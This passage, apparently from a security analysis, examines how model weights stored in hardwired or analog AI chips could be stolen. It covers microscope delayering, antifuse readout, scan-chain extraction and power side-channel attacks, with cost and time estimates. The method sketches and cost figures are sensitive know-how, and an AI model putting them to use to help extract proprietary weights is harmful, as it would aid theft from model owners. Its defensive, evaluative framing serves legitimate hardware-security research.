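| Chowdhury and colleagues | DeepSeekMoE, 16 billion | Converter rounding | 61.3% | 55.0% | 61.0% (only the experts in analog) |
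| Karfakis and Gupta | Phi-4, 14 billion | Noise and drift after one day, plus 6-bit converters | 74.4% | 27.0% | 72.2% (weights and inputs transformed) |

Each group used its own benchmarks and simulated different hardware, so comparisons across rows mean little. Phi-4's 27% is close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions. OLMoE lost far less accuracy, but Chowdhury and colleagues added only programming noise.

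The three corrections work differently, and each has consequences for security.

Büchel and colleagues retrained the model with random noise in its weights until it could tolerate the errors. They used 20 billion tokens of text that the original model had generated, less than 1% of the amount in its original training. The retrained model also runs well on digital hardware with its weights rounded to 4 bits, so the owner can use one version on both kinds of chip. The retraining would also help a thief with an inexact copy, because a model that tolerates errors in writing weights to the chip should also tolerate errors in reading them out.

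Chowdhury and colleagues moved the most sensitive parts of two models, OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE, to digital hardware. Like GPT-oss, these are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, called experts. Every token passes through the attention layers, so errors there affect everything. In OLMoE these layers contain 3.9% of the weights, but putting them alone in analog hurt accuracy more than putting 87.5% of the experts there. The most accurate setup in their main comparison keeps the attention layers, the output layer and a quarter of the experts digital, which together make up 29% of the weights. The weights most sensitive to error would then sit in ordinary memory, without the protection of the analog arrays. Keeping everything in analog would avoid this and save a great deal of energy, but it would be somewhat less accurate and, by their estimates,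 much slower.

Karfakis and Gupta changed the numbers in the arrays without changing what the layer computes. A few unusually large weights force the chip to use a coarse scale for all the others, so they mix the weights together to even them out and undo the mixing afterwards. With R and S as mixing matrices and μ as the average input, the identity is:

Wx = Rᵀ(RWSᵀ)S(x − μ) + Wμ

The arrays hold RWSᵀ instead of the weight matrix W, where R and S are mixing matrices, and digital circuits do the remaining computation. A thief who read the arrays would get mixed weights, but the mixing isn't encryption. The mixing matrices come from a standard family and the chip applies them to every input, so nobody designed them to be secret. A thief who knew them could undo the mixing exactly or run the model in its mixed form.

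All these designs keep some weights outside the arrays, even before any correction. In Karfakis and Gupta's simulations, for example, the model's input and output layers remain digital.

IBM researchers have also studied running mixture-of-experts models on analog memory stacked in three dimensions, which would fit far more weights into the same area. Büchel and colleagues say such hardware could hold models with billions or even trillions of weights and use up to a thousand times less energy than graphics processors. Today's analog chips are far from holding a whole frontier model, but if this hardware is built, it could store one in cells that never need reloading.

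### Writing weights means reading them too

The masks for a crossbar define a grid of blank cells that is the same for every model. The factory never needs to see the weights, and the owner can program the finished chips in its own building. This is the clearest security advantage of analog arrays over mask ROM, where the weights are part of the manufacturing data.

A small malicious circuit added at the design firm or factory could expose a chip's weights even if a trusted party programs them securely. Wu and colleagues simulated an attack in which a special input image activated such a circuit, allowing the attacker to infer the weights from the chip's power use. With sufficiently fine converters, they recovered more than 90% of the weights. The network was tiny, with about 41,000 weights for recognising handwritten digits, and they did not build the chip.

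The writing process creates another opening for theft. To set a cell, the chip applies a pulse, measures the conductance, compares it with the target and applies another pulse if necessary. Engineers call this program-and-verify, and Büchel and colleagues describe programming noise as the error that remains after it. The process requires a circuit that measures the cells, so a non-volatile analog chip that uses it leaves the factory with a readout circuit. Whether the chip is sealed depends on where that circuit's measurements go.

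Even if a chip kept its measurements internal and reported only whether each cell was above or below its target, an attacker who could choose the targets and run the check without writing to the cells could still work out the weights. For a weight with 16 possible levels, four checks identify the level. At a million checks a second, reading 8 billion cells would take about nine hours. A better protection is to disable the programming interface permanently once the weights are in place.

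The owner may have good reasons not to do that, because converters need calibration and cells that drift may need reprogramming. Karfakis and Gupta simulated arrays that went five days without reprogramming. Their corrected image-recognition models lost at most 1.7 percentage points of accuracy, while the accuracy of the unmodified ones collapsed. Showing that a chip could last for years without reprogramming would take much more evidence. A chip that does need reprogramming needs the correct weights, which its own cells no longer hold exactly, so someone has to keep a master copy and send it to the chip again. This gives a thief another copy to look for and a transfer to intercept.

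Rewritable cells also allow an attack that metal wiring prevents, in which someone sets stored values to zero and watches the output. An attacker who can use the write circuit could try this unless the owner disables writing.

### Whether a model can die with its chip

Some researchers think analog weights may be worthless to a thief for a different reason. Hinton's *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) contrasts digital models, which are "immortal" because the same weights run on any suitable machine, with systems that learn to use the quirks of a particular piece of hardware. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes his earlier definition, in which the weights of such a system "are only useful for that specific hardware instance".

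Hinton wanted to save energy, but his idea would also hinder theft, because even a perfect copy of the weights would be useless on any other chip.

Language models seem not to need fine-tuning on each analog chip that runs them, even though every chip has its own errors. Büchel and colleagues tuned their model to noise in general and then tested it with ten random sets of errors, each standing in for a different chip. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, typically varied by only about 0.3 percentage points, so the same weights file would work on all of those chips, including a thief's. Ulmann and colleagues, who apply the term "mortal computation" to analog inference chips, therefore seem to go too far, at least for language models, when they argue that owners can't train a network once and copy its weights to other chips without some fine-tuning on each.

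An owner could still tune each model to its own chip, which would protect against theft of the weight file better than against measurement of the chip's cells. Suppose the owner's file gives a weight as 0.50, but the cell ends up at 0.53, and the owner adjusts the rest of the network to compensate. A thief who writes the stolen file to another chip might get 0.48, and the adjustments would no longer fit. But a thief who measures the cells gets 0.53, the value the network was tuned for, and can use it on a digital processor, which adds no analog errors.

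Some errors come from the converters and wiring rather than the cells, so measuring the cells would not reveal them. If the owner had also tuned the model to those errors, the thief would have to measure them separately or retrain the copy.

The figures for OLMoE suggest how well a copy would work without such tuning. A thief who measured every cell perfectly and ran the weights digitally would match the victim chip's score of 61.1%, compared with 63.2% for the original model. Writing the weights to a second analog chip would add a second set of errors. If the two sets are independent and equally large, the typical total error grows by a factor of √2 (about 1.4). Chowdhury and colleagues found that the model still scored 58.5% with 1.5 times the normal noise, so the second chip should score slightly higher. At 2.5 times the normal noise, the score fell to 49.7%, so a thief with poor measurements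 would have a much worse copy.

A thief may be able to repair even a badly damaged copy of a model. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports a simulation in which analog noise reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score on a reasoning test to 38%. Training a small adapter without changing the noisy weights raised the score to 71%. The same training also improved the digital version, which still scored about 15 points higher. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, likewise improved noisy Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights by training only adapters. A thief with an inexact copy would face much the same problem, though neither group was trying to repair a stolen model. The thief could also work on digital hardware, where training is easier.

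The thief would need training text, which could come from public sources or from the stolen chip's answers. The computing is affordable. Büchel and colleagues retrained all of Phi-3-mini in about 230 hours on 96 V100s, an older graphics processor. Based on their comparison with the newer A100, the same job would take roughly 3,700 A100-hours, or about $7,400 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Larger models would cost more to retrain, but still a small fraction of what their original training cost.

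Device-specific tuning is therefore most useful against a thief who has only the file and cannot retrain it, and weak against a rival laboratory or a state that holds the chip. A designer who wants copies to fail completely would do better to scramble the weights with a secret key derived from each chip's manufacturing variations, because decrypting with the wrong key produces a model too damaged to repair.

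Truly mortal weights would also be a problem for their owner. *Mortal Computation* (2023) points out that when the hardware fails, the knowledge and behaviour it acquired are lost too. A digital backup would prevent this loss, but it could be stolen. Without a backup, the owner would have to train a replacement on the old chip's answers while it still worked, and a thief who could send the chip enough queries could do the same.

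## Reading weights from an opened chip

A thief who holds a hardwired chip can take it apart and look for the weights in its physical structure. This destroys the chip, but the thief no longer needs it after copying the model. The argument that hardwiring protects weights depends on this work costing more than the weights are worth. Li puts the cost of extracting a model from an ITA device at over $50,000. Whether such figures are realistic depends on how clearly the weights show up under a microscope and how long it takes to photograph billions of them.

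### From chip to image

Engineers have taken chips apart for decades, for example to look for tampering or identify counterfeits. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, describes the usual steps.

The engineer removes the chip's package and then strips away the chip's layers one at a time, a process called delayering. Many teams first cut through a sample chip to learn each layer's thickness and composition. The surface has to stay flat during delayering, because even a slight tilt exposes different layers in different places.

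A scanning electron microscope then photographs each exposed layer. It moves a narrow beam of electrons across the surface and measures the electrons that come back from each point. Metal and insulation return different amounts, so the wires stand out. Each image covers only a small square, so software joins overlapping images into a map of the layer, then lines up the maps of different layers. Other software recognises the transistors, wires and vias and traces their connections to produce a netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and how they connect.

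Reading a mask ROM takes less work than this. The ROM is a regular grid, and only one or two of the chip's layers differ from one model to another. The thief needs to see which connection the factory made at each position, and does not need a netlist of the whole chip.

Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026), in *CRESS*, interviewed hardware security experts and built a formula from their answers that scores the severity of attacks from 0 to 10. Reading keys from an unprotected permanent memory scored 7.36, the highest of the six cases they scored. The attacker needs only individual microscope images, which don't have to be joined, and a laboratory with no special equipment for attacking chips. Stealing the design of a multiplier scored 2.17. That attack is harder because it requires part of the netlist, but most of the gap comes from its smaller impact on the device's users.

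A model thief has to track where each image belongs, because a weight that is read correctly but put in the wrong place is still an error. The regular grid makes this easier, because software can count its rows and columns.

Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) note in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* that video-game enthusiasts already read mask ROMs at scale to preserve old games, using software that anyone can download. The same principle applies to HC1, though its features are much smaller and it holds far more data.

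### Metal is easier to see than doping

A factory can set a ROM's bits by adding or leaving out metal connections, or by doping, which means adding small numbers of other atoms to the silicon to change how it conducts. A missing piece of metal shows up in an ordinary electron microscope image because it changes the shape and material at that spot. Doping doesn't change the shape and barely changes the material. Hepp and colleagues say that a scanning electron microscope cannot detect doping changes by their appearance. An attacker can still find them with voltage contrast, which makes differences in electrical behaviour visible.

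Designers of hardwired chips have mostly stored the weights in metal layers. Taalas changes two metal layers to put a new model on its chip. HNLPU's weights are in upper metal layers, which have wider wires, so a thief would reach them early and could use a coarser image. Using metal saves photomasks and lets a factory prepare partly finished chips before the model is ready, but it also makes the weights easiest to see under a microscope. Storing the weights in doping would slow a thief down, though the designer would have to commit to the weights much earlier in manufacturing.

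### When the weights are part of the logic

ITA turns each weight into a small circuit of adders, so a thief would have to recognise logic rather than read weights from a grid. The best-known public example of such work is *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* (2008), in which Nohl, Evans and colleagues reconstructed the secret cipher in the Mifare Classic, a chip used in public transport cards and door passes. Its manufacturer had sold more than a billion of them and kept the cipher secret for 14 years.

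The chip measures about one square millimetre and has six layers. The team polished the layers away and photographed them with an ordinary optical microscope. The polishing was never perfectly even, so each set of pictures showed parts of different layers, and the team combined several sets.

The chip contains several thousand logic gates of only about 70 types. Once the team had marked an example of each type, software found the others in less than ten minutes. The team then traced the wires around the cipher, largely by hand. They caught their mistakes by repeating their checks and by testing whether the circuit had statistical properties expected of a cipher. They later wrote scripts that correctly identified more than 95% of the metal connections.

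ITA's weights have 4 bits, so the device needs at most 16 kinds of multiplier. If every multiplier for the same weight had the same layout, a thief could search for 16 patterns, much as Nohl and colleagues searched for 70. But design software usually simplifies neighbouring circuits together, which would blur the boundaries between multipliers. The thief would then have to trace individual gates. At Li's figure of 243 gates per weight, TinyLlama would have about 270 billion gates. Weights built into logic would therefore be much harder to read than weights in a ROM.

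### Memories that hide their contents better

The secure weight module would keep its weights in write-once memory. One common kind uses antifuses, each of which starts out as a thin insulator between two conductors. To store a 1, the chip applies a high voltage that punctures the insulator and permanently connects the conductors.

The insulator in a modern antifuse is about a nanometre thick, and a scanning electron microscope cannot show the puncture in it. A transmission electron microscope can, because it sends electrons through a very thin slice of the chip, but each slice costs around $3,000 to cut and photograph. Zonenberg and colleagues at the security firm IOActive estimated that reading a 256-bit key this way would cost more than half a million dollars. Synopsys, which designed the antifuse memory they studied, had advertised that the memory's contents were "virtually impossible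 to detect" by physical attack.

The IOActive team then found a much cheaper method. Their target was the RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller made in a 40-nanometre process, with 98,304 bits of antifuse memory. They stripped the chip down to the metal contacts of its memory cells and read many cells in a single scan with a focused ion beam, which deposits electric charge wherever it lands. The charge leaks away through a punctured antifuse, making that cell's contact look bright, but stays on the other contacts, which look dark.

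The team had not fully solved the problem, because two cells share each contact and a bright contact shows only that at least one of them holds a 1. This may be enough to recover a key, especially if the neighbouring cells are empty. The team expected that grounding one of the two rows would distinguish the two cells, but had not tried it.

Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *RP2350 Hacking Challenge*, a companion report, estimate that a skilled attacker would need one or two weeks to develop the method on test chips and then one or two days per target. A university laboratory charges about $200 an hour for the ion beam machine, or two to three times as much with an operator. Even two full working days at the higher rate would cost less than $10,000, compared with half a million for the slices. Estimates of the cost of an attack tend to assume the best method known at the time, and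 a better one can make them obsolete. (Hepp and colleagues, writing a year later, still list antifuses as a defence against memory readout.)

A language model contains far more data than a key. Storing 8 billion weights at 4 bits each would take about 325,000 memories the size of the RP2350's. IOActive's report suggests that reading that whole memory might take an extra day of machine time. At that rate, one machine would need almost 900 years to read the model. A specialised machine would surely be faster, but a method that is practical for stealing keys can still be far too slow for stealing models.

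Electron microscopes can also reveal the charge stored in flash memory. Hepp and colleagues cite a readout by Courbon and colleagues, who said their equipment was available in ordinary laboratories. Zonenberg and colleagues mention a successful readout of flash made in a 350-nanometre process, far coarser than current processes.

In both cases the attacker was reading ordinary bits and only had to tell a charged cell from an uncharged one. In an analog array, an attacker would have to distinguish many levels. According to IOActive's report, ion beam images give a rough idea of how much charge a contact holds but cannot measure its voltage. Tiny needles can measure resistance directly, one cell at a time. At one cell a second, 8 billion cells would take more than 250 years.

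None of these attacks involved resistive or phase-change cells. The conducting path in a resistive cell resembles a punctured antifuse, so reading cells in slices would probably be slow and expensive here too. Even with 100 cells in every slice, reading 8 billion cells would cost about $240 billion at IOActive's price. Voltage contrast might separate cells that conduct well from cells that conduct badly, but a good copy would require finer distinctions. Analog arrays therefore seem much harder to read by microscope than mask ROM, and a thief would do better to look for a way into the chip's own measurement circuits.

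Tamper detection cannot protect a chip that has already been taken apart. Some security chips have a mesh of wires that detects drilling, but according to IOActive's report, such shields hardly hinder voltage contrast, because the attacker no longer needs the chip to work. Other devices store secrets in battery-powered memory and erase them when they detect tampering, but a hardwired chip cannot erase its weights because they are fixed in its circuitry.

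The report advises chip designers not to leave long-lived secrets unencrypted in any memory cells, including mask ROM. A ROM-based inference chip could follow this advice by storing encrypted weights, but it would need decryption circuits next to every array and a key stored elsewhere. HNLPU and ITA could not easily encrypt their weights because the weights are the wiring of the arithmetic circuits.

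### How long it would take to photograph HC1

HC1 has an area of 815 square millimetres. Imaging one layer at 10 nanometres per pixel takes about 8 trillion pixels. At one byte per pixel, the images would fill 8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk. A microscope recording 10 million pixels a second would take a little over nine days, not counting the time to move the chip, refocus and repeat bad images.

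Published imaging times are much longer. University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) gives times for a chip 1.5 millimetres on each side. Imaging the whole chip at the finest resolution and the slowest setting, 100 microseconds per pixel, takes almost 31 days. That covers 5,625 images, each 20 micrometres wide, with pixels of about 10 nanometres. HC1 has 362 times the area and would take about 2 million such images.

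A more recent experiment recorded how long it took to photograph smaller features. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether microscope images could expose changes to the logic of four chips, made in 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. One team created ten differences between each chip and its design files, and another photographed the chips and looked for the differences. Photographing 0.962 square millimetres of the 28-nanometre chip took about 36 hours.

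The table below scales these rates up to one layer of HC1 with a single microscope. The costs assume that an electron microscope rents for $200 an hour, the same price as the ion beam machine.

| Basis for the rate | Time | Machine cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million pixels a second (assumed) | 9.4 days | $45,000 |
| 3.2 microseconds per pixel, a faster setting in the University of Florida lecture | 10 months | $1.4 million |
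| Puschner and colleagues' 28-nanometre chip | 3.5 years | $6.1 million |
| 100 microseconds per pixel, with overheads (University of Florida) | 31 years | $54 million |

The slowest rate is unlikely to stop a thief, who would read a large chip at a faster setting and accept noisier images. The work is also easy to divide. Ten microscopes, each photographing a different part of the chip, would match Puschner and colleagues' rate and finish a layer in about four months.

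Halving the pixel width quadruples the estimated time, and doubling it cuts the time to a quarter. Taalas has not published which metal layers hold the model or how wide their wires are, so the pixel width of 10 nanometres is a guess. Reading both of the layers that change would double every figure in the table.

HC1 would be difficult to strip evenly because it is nearly 3 centimetres across, and the model may take up most of it. IOActive had to expose only 0.078 square millimetres of memory and could damage everything around it. A thief could do as Nohl and colleagues did, accepting uneven results and combining good regions from several chips.

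HC1 is also built on a 6-nanometre process, whereas Karadağ and colleagues found that published research mostly covers chips from 180 down to 28 nanometres. Only four papers dealt with FinFETs, a type of transistor that manufacturers adopted at about 22 nanometres and use in newer chips like HC1. The team also tried to reproduce results from the 30 published tools and datasets, and succeeded with seven. A thief would therefore have to develop much of the software.

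The best-equipped attackers can probably do more than the public record shows. The equipment costs millions of dollars, and Karadağ and colleagues say that practical use is concentrated in national security and checking supply chains. Such work rarely appears in journals. If the model is stored in the metal above the transistors, a thief who wants only the weights can also ignore the transistors, which have the smallest features.

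X-rays can reveal features this small without stripping the layers. In 2024, Aidukas and colleagues made a three-dimensional map of part of a 7-nanometre chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. Fattaruso reports in *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* that collecting the data took 40 hours and could in theory take one hour. But at the team's rate of about 14,000 points a second, 40 hours covers a cube only about 5 micrometres wide. Covering HC1's whole area to a depth of just 100 nanometres would take about 2,900 years, or 72 years at the theoretical speed. X-rays are more useful to a thief for studying a small sample of the chip, to learn what to look for in the microscope images.

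The HC1's model is public, which would give a thief another advantage. A thief who photographed part of the chip could match the images to the public weights and work out how the chip encodes them. The thief would have to account for how Taalas rounds the weights, but could test different guesses. IOActive similarly wrote known patterns into blank RP2350s to learn how the memory orders its bits.

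Matching images to known weights would also produce many labelled examples for training recognition software. Karadağ and colleagues call the lack of such examples a major obstacle, because labelling images by hand is slow and software trained on one chip often fails on another. If Taalas later made a chip for a secret model by changing only the same two metal layers, most of what a thief had learned from the Llama chip would still apply.

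### Misread weights

Microscope images of chips always contain errors. Dust hides details, uneven stripping leaves residue, and closely spaced wires blur together. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that people will still have to correct the software's output and that a perfect result requires several samples of the same chip.

Puschner and colleagues' results show that accuracy falls as features shrink. They found all ten differences on each of the three older chips but only seven on the 28-nanometre one, where they also raised 360 false alarms among about 1.5 million logic cells (0.025%). They compared their images with the design files, which a thief would not have. But better microscopes were available, and one of the researchers, Steffen Becker, says in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* that machine learning could probably find the changes they missed.

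A model tolerates misread bits better than a key does. If a thief misreads 1% of bits at random, the chance of getting all 256 bits of a key right is about 8%. Otherwise the thief has to try changing a few bits at a time until the key works.

It is less clear how many wrong weights a model can tolerate. *SoK*, Potluri and Koushanfar's survey of model theft from neural-network hardware, distinguishes exact copies from approximate ones that imitate the model's behaviour. It lists the trade-off between the thief's effort and the copy's accuracy as an open problem. Its categories of attack do not include photographing the chip.

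Studies of compressed models give some indirect evidence of how misread weights would affect a copied model. Li cites research in which rounding weights to 4 bits, or even 3, reduced accuracy by less than 1%. But rounding moves each weight to a nearby value, whereas a misread connection can turn the largest positive weight into the largest negative one.

A rough calculation allows for this. Suppose that every misread replaces a weight with a random one from the same layer, and that the weights average zero. The difference between two independent random weights has twice the variance of a single weight. If the thief misreads a fraction p of the weights, the error in the layer's output, relative to the output's typical size, is therefore about:

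√(2p)

With Puschner and colleagues' false-alarm rate of 0.025%, the error is about 2%. With 1% of the weights wrong, it is 14%.

The simulations of analog chips suggest that a model may still work with an error of 14%. The programming noise that IBM researchers measured is typically 3% to 5% of the largest weight in a column. If that weight is about 3.5 times the typical size, which is realistic for a few thousand weights that follow a bell curve, the noise is 10% to 18% of a typical weight. OLMoE lost only about two percentage points of accuracy with this noise. A copy with 1% of its weights misread might lose about as much.

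The comparison has weaknesses. Misreads are rare but large, while analog noise changes every weight a little, so a model may respond differently to the two even if the average error is the same. Some weights also matter far more than others. Misreads may cluster, since a speck of dust could hide hundreds of neighbouring weights and an error in joining two images could shift every weight in a row. If the thief misunderstood the encoding and confused two possible values, the whole copy would probably fail.

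A thief can find and correct many of these errors. Confusing two values would affect every part of the chip in the same way, so it would be easy to notice. Dust falls in different places on different chips, so the thief could correct most of the errors it causes by comparing several chips. Reading three chips would triple the work, but if 1% of the weights on each were misread and the errors were independent, taking the value that appeared in at least two of the readings would leave about 0.03% wrong. The thief could also send the same inputs to a working chip and the copy, and look for differences in the answers. A little further training might repair the remaining errors, as it did in the analog simulations.

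Combining readings from several chips works because the chips all contain the same weights. Makers of devices that store keys can prevent this by giving each device a different key.

### What a readout would cost

Li estimates that reading a language model out of a hardwired chip would cost more than $50,000. This is the only published estimate available for this comparison, and it does not fit Li's other figures. According to Li, buying the equipment would cost $500,000 to $2 million, and renting a facility would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a day for three to six months. The rental would therefore total between $450,000 for 90 days at the lower rate and $1.8 million for 180 days at the higher rate. A budget of $50,000 would pay for five to ten days.

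Li's baseline for measuring the benefit of ITA, copying unencrypted weights from a graphics processor with ordinary software, is just as uncertain. The paper puts the cost of this at $2,000 in one place and $1,000 in another, and elsewhere says the equipment costs nothing and the work takes less than an hour. It also gives the increase in cost as both 25-fold and 50- to 500-fold. Whichever figure is right, the comparison makes hardwiring look better than it should, because a company with valuable weights would normally encrypt them.

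Li's estimate of three to six months is based on work with cryptographic chips, which have much smaller circuits. Li does not calculate how long it would take to photograph or interpret a billion weights. ITA would use an older 28-nanometre process, whose larger features would help a thief, but it would hide the weights in logic.

At the three faster rates in the table, machine time for HC1 would cost $45,000 to $6.1 million per layer. Hiring an operator could double or triple that, and the thief would also have to pay for stripping the chips and developing the software. Renting makes little sense for a job lasting years. IOActive's report puts the price of an ion beam machine at several hundred thousand dollars. If an electron microscope costs about the same, ten would cost several million, and the thief could reuse them on the next chip.

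Li argues that the cost of extraction would deter theft of models that cost between $500,000 and $5 million to train, such as a general model adapted to a specialised field, and recommends extra protection for models that cost more than $50 million. The deterrence claim is plausible if a readout costs millions, because a business rival could train a similar model for the same money, but much less plausible if a readout costs $100,000.

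The most valuable models are also the largest, so they cost more to read. A trillion-weight model would fill 50 next-generation Taalas chips, and a thief would have to read all of them. If these chips were the size of HC1, photographing one layer of each would cost between $2.3 million and $305 million, or about 3% to almost four times the reported cost of training GPT-4. The protection therefore depends heavily on the speed of the thief's microscopes, and a state that already owns fast ones for other purposes would pay much less than these rental prices.

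## Reading weights without opening the chip

A thief has reason to photograph a chip only if the weights can't be obtained more easily while it is running. A running chip can reveal information about its weights through its factory test circuits, its power use, and the answers it sends to anyone connected to it. How much these reveal varies greatly between designs. Li's proposed ITA would reveal weights through its normal connection to the host computer, whereas a chip that returns only text is much harder to copy.

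### Factory test circuits

A factory must check every chip for defects, but most circuits have no direct connection to the outside. Designers therefore link the chip's registers, which hold intermediate results, into a long line called a scan chain. In test mode, the registers pass their bits along the line and out through a pin. The tester runs the chip for a few steps, stops it, shifts out the bits and compares them with the correct values.

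Potluri and Aysu (2021) showed in *Stealing Neural Network Models through the Scan Chain* that this access is enough to recover a network's weights. Their attacker works for an outside testing company, knows how the network's layers fit together and has worked out the position of each register in the chain. The attacker reads only the results each layer produces, not the weights.

The networks in the study use ReLU, a function that replaces negative results with zero. To find a weight in the first layer, the attacker sets every input except one to zero and raises that input until the neuron's output is positive, then raises it again and measures how much the output changes. In one example, the weight is 0.0385 and the neuron's offset is −0.0236. An input of 1.4 gives an output of 0.0303, and an input of 2.4 gives 0.0688. Because the input rose by 1, the difference between the outputs, 0.0385,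 is the weight.

For deeper layers, the attacker uses standard optimisation software to find an input that switches on just one neuron in the previous layer. Potluri and Aysu tested the attack on six networks with 210 to 100,480 parameters. The largest network took about 43,000 queries, compared with about 3 million for an earlier attack that used only the network's final outputs. No recovered value was off by more than a ten-trillionth. They ran every test on a simulated accelerator that used 64-bit numbers, and they left networks with lower-precision weights for later work.

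The risk to a hardwired chip depends on which circuits its tests need to access. In ITA, the multipliers are ordinary logic, which factories normally test with scan chains. If the scan chain included the register behind each multiplier, a tester could set the input to 1 and read out the weight.

Potluri and Aysu list several defences designed for cryptographic chips but do not estimate the overhead they would add to an AI chip. One of them, Secure Scan, disconnects the secret key while the chip is in test mode. This would not work for ITA because the weights are part of the circuits that the factory is testing.

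Mask ROM is easier to test safely. The chip can read through its own memory, combine all the bits into a short checksum and report only that number. If every BitROM array had a 32-bit checksum, a chip with 8 billion weights would output less than 8 kilobytes of checksums. The test would have to cover each whole array in a fixed order, because a tester who could choose the addresses could run it on a few bits at a time and work out what they were.

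A checksum shows that an array is faulty but not which cell caused the fault, and engineers want to know that when too many chips fail. A company could test individual cells on chips that carry a public model, provided that the chips with the secret model differ only in their weights.

The maker can also disable the test port permanently before selling the chip, for example by blowing a fuse. This doesn't stop a testing company that handles the chip beforehand from using the port. It also makes later faults harder to diagnose, which matters in a system where one faulty chip can idle dozens of others.

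### How power use reveals a weight

Digital circuits use much of their power when wires switch between 0 and 1. How many wires switch depends on the values in the calculation, so a recording of the chip's power use (a trace) contains information about the weights.

In correlation power analysis, the attacker records traces for many known inputs. The attacker then guesses a weight, predicts how much power each multiplication would use, and checks how closely the predictions follow the measurements. A common prediction is the number of 1s in the binary result. Suppose a chip multiplies four inputs by a secret weight:

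| Input | 1s in the result if the weight is 3 | 1s in the result if the weight is 5 | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3.1 |

The measurements fit weights of 3 and 6 equally well, because doubling a binary number moves its digits without changing how many 1s it has. The attacker can usually tell the two apart after the chip adds the result to another number.

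Real measurements also include the power used by the rest of the chip. If that power is unrelated to the input, the attacker can average it out because the weight is the same every time. Using 100 times as many traces reduces this noise by a factor of 10. *ARMOR-IMC* (2026) points out that in-memory chips increase the risk by keeping each weight in one place and repeating the same steps. Li gives a similar warning about ITA and puts the cost of the equipment at about $50,000 for an oscilloscope and $20,000 for electromagnetic probes.

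### Experiments on in-memory chips

Digital in-memory chips often add up their results in an adder tree, which combines numbers in pairs until one total remains. *Extracting Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Through Power Analysis of Adder-Trees* (Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a small design of this kind, based on a published chip with 256 four-bit weights in each column. The researchers chose inputs that let only one weight into the adder tree at a time. The power traces then fell into five groups, according to the number of 1s in the weight, from zero to four.

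To separate the weights within a group, they added a known weight to each. For example, 7, 11, 13 and 14 all contain three 1s in binary. Adding 1 gives 8, 12, 14 and 15, which contain one, two, three and four 1s, so each sum uses a different amount of power.

The attack recovered 100% of the weights, but Mir and colleagues ran it on a simulated circuit in a 40-nanometre process, with no measurement noise. They argue that the patterns are clear enough to survive noise, but did not test this.

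In analog arrays, the cells switch very little, so attackers target the converters that turn the results into digital numbers. In *TraceFormer*, Siyadatzadeh, Mehrafrooz and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to infer an 8-bit converter's output from its power use. They trained it on 25,600 traces, 100 for each possible output, and it identified the output correctly for 93% of new traces. To read the weights, an attacker would apply a voltage to one row at a time, so that each output represented a single weight.

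Siyadatzadeh and colleagues tested only the step that reads the converter. They built the converter's digital half on an FPGA and used a microcontroller to imitate the analog half, with no memory array attached. In a real array, the current from a single cell may be too small for the converter to register.

The simulated attack by Wu and colleagues relied on a malicious circuit in the chip to isolate one converter at a time. They expect the attack to be harder without that circuit because the attacker would have to work out which weight caused which part of the signal.

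A power attack can also target users' data instead of the model. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PowerGAN*, reconstructed brain scans from the power use of a simulated analog chip processing them to detect tumours. The attack worked even when the noise was 20% of the strongest signal. It is evidence of a privacy risk rather than of model theft, because it did not recover any weights.

Physical experiments on other chips show how much harder real measurements are. The survey *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021) describes an attack that needed 100,000 traces to recover nine integer weights from an FPGA. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026) still calls for tests of these risks on real memory-based chips.

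### From a few weights to a whole model

Recovering individual weights does not show that an attacker could copy a whole network. To predict the power use of the second layer, the attacker has to know what the first layer sent it, which depends on the weights recovered so far. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, tested whether an attacker could get all the way through a trained network. They simulated perfect measurements with no noise and counted the traces needed for a copy that worked as well as the original:

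| Target | Layers | Weights | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

By comparison, the same kind of attack recovers a key for AES, a standard encryption method, from fewer than ten traces.

The number of traces needed grew exponentially with the number of layers, while the number of weights seemed to matter little. Depth matters partly because a network discards information as it works. Deeper layers receive less varied numbers, which makes it harder to tell possible weights apart. Analysing the 200,000 traces for ResNet-18 cost over $5,000 in computing.

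Noise made the attack far less effective. Qaiss and colleagues estimated a realistic noise level from an earlier attack on a graphics processor for small devices. With 12.24 million traces, they recovered 34% of the weights in the first layer of a trained image network and less than 2% of those in the second. They conclude that current methods are unlikely to work on large language models.

HC1 could generate 12.24 million tokens in 12 minutes, so a thief could collect enough traces quickly. The greater difficulty is that the chip uses so many weights at once. Generating 17,000 tokens a second with 8 billion weights requires an average of about 136,000 multiplications every nanosecond, and a measurement of the chip's total power use combines them all.

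Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, measured how quickly individual weights become hidden when a circuit multiplies the same input by several weights at once, as happens in every layer of a language model. In theory, with no noise, the attack stopped working reliably at about 15 simultaneous multiplications, and on a real FPGA it failed at eight. Recording more power traces doesn't solve this, because the power used by the other multipliers depends on the same input and does not average out like random noise.

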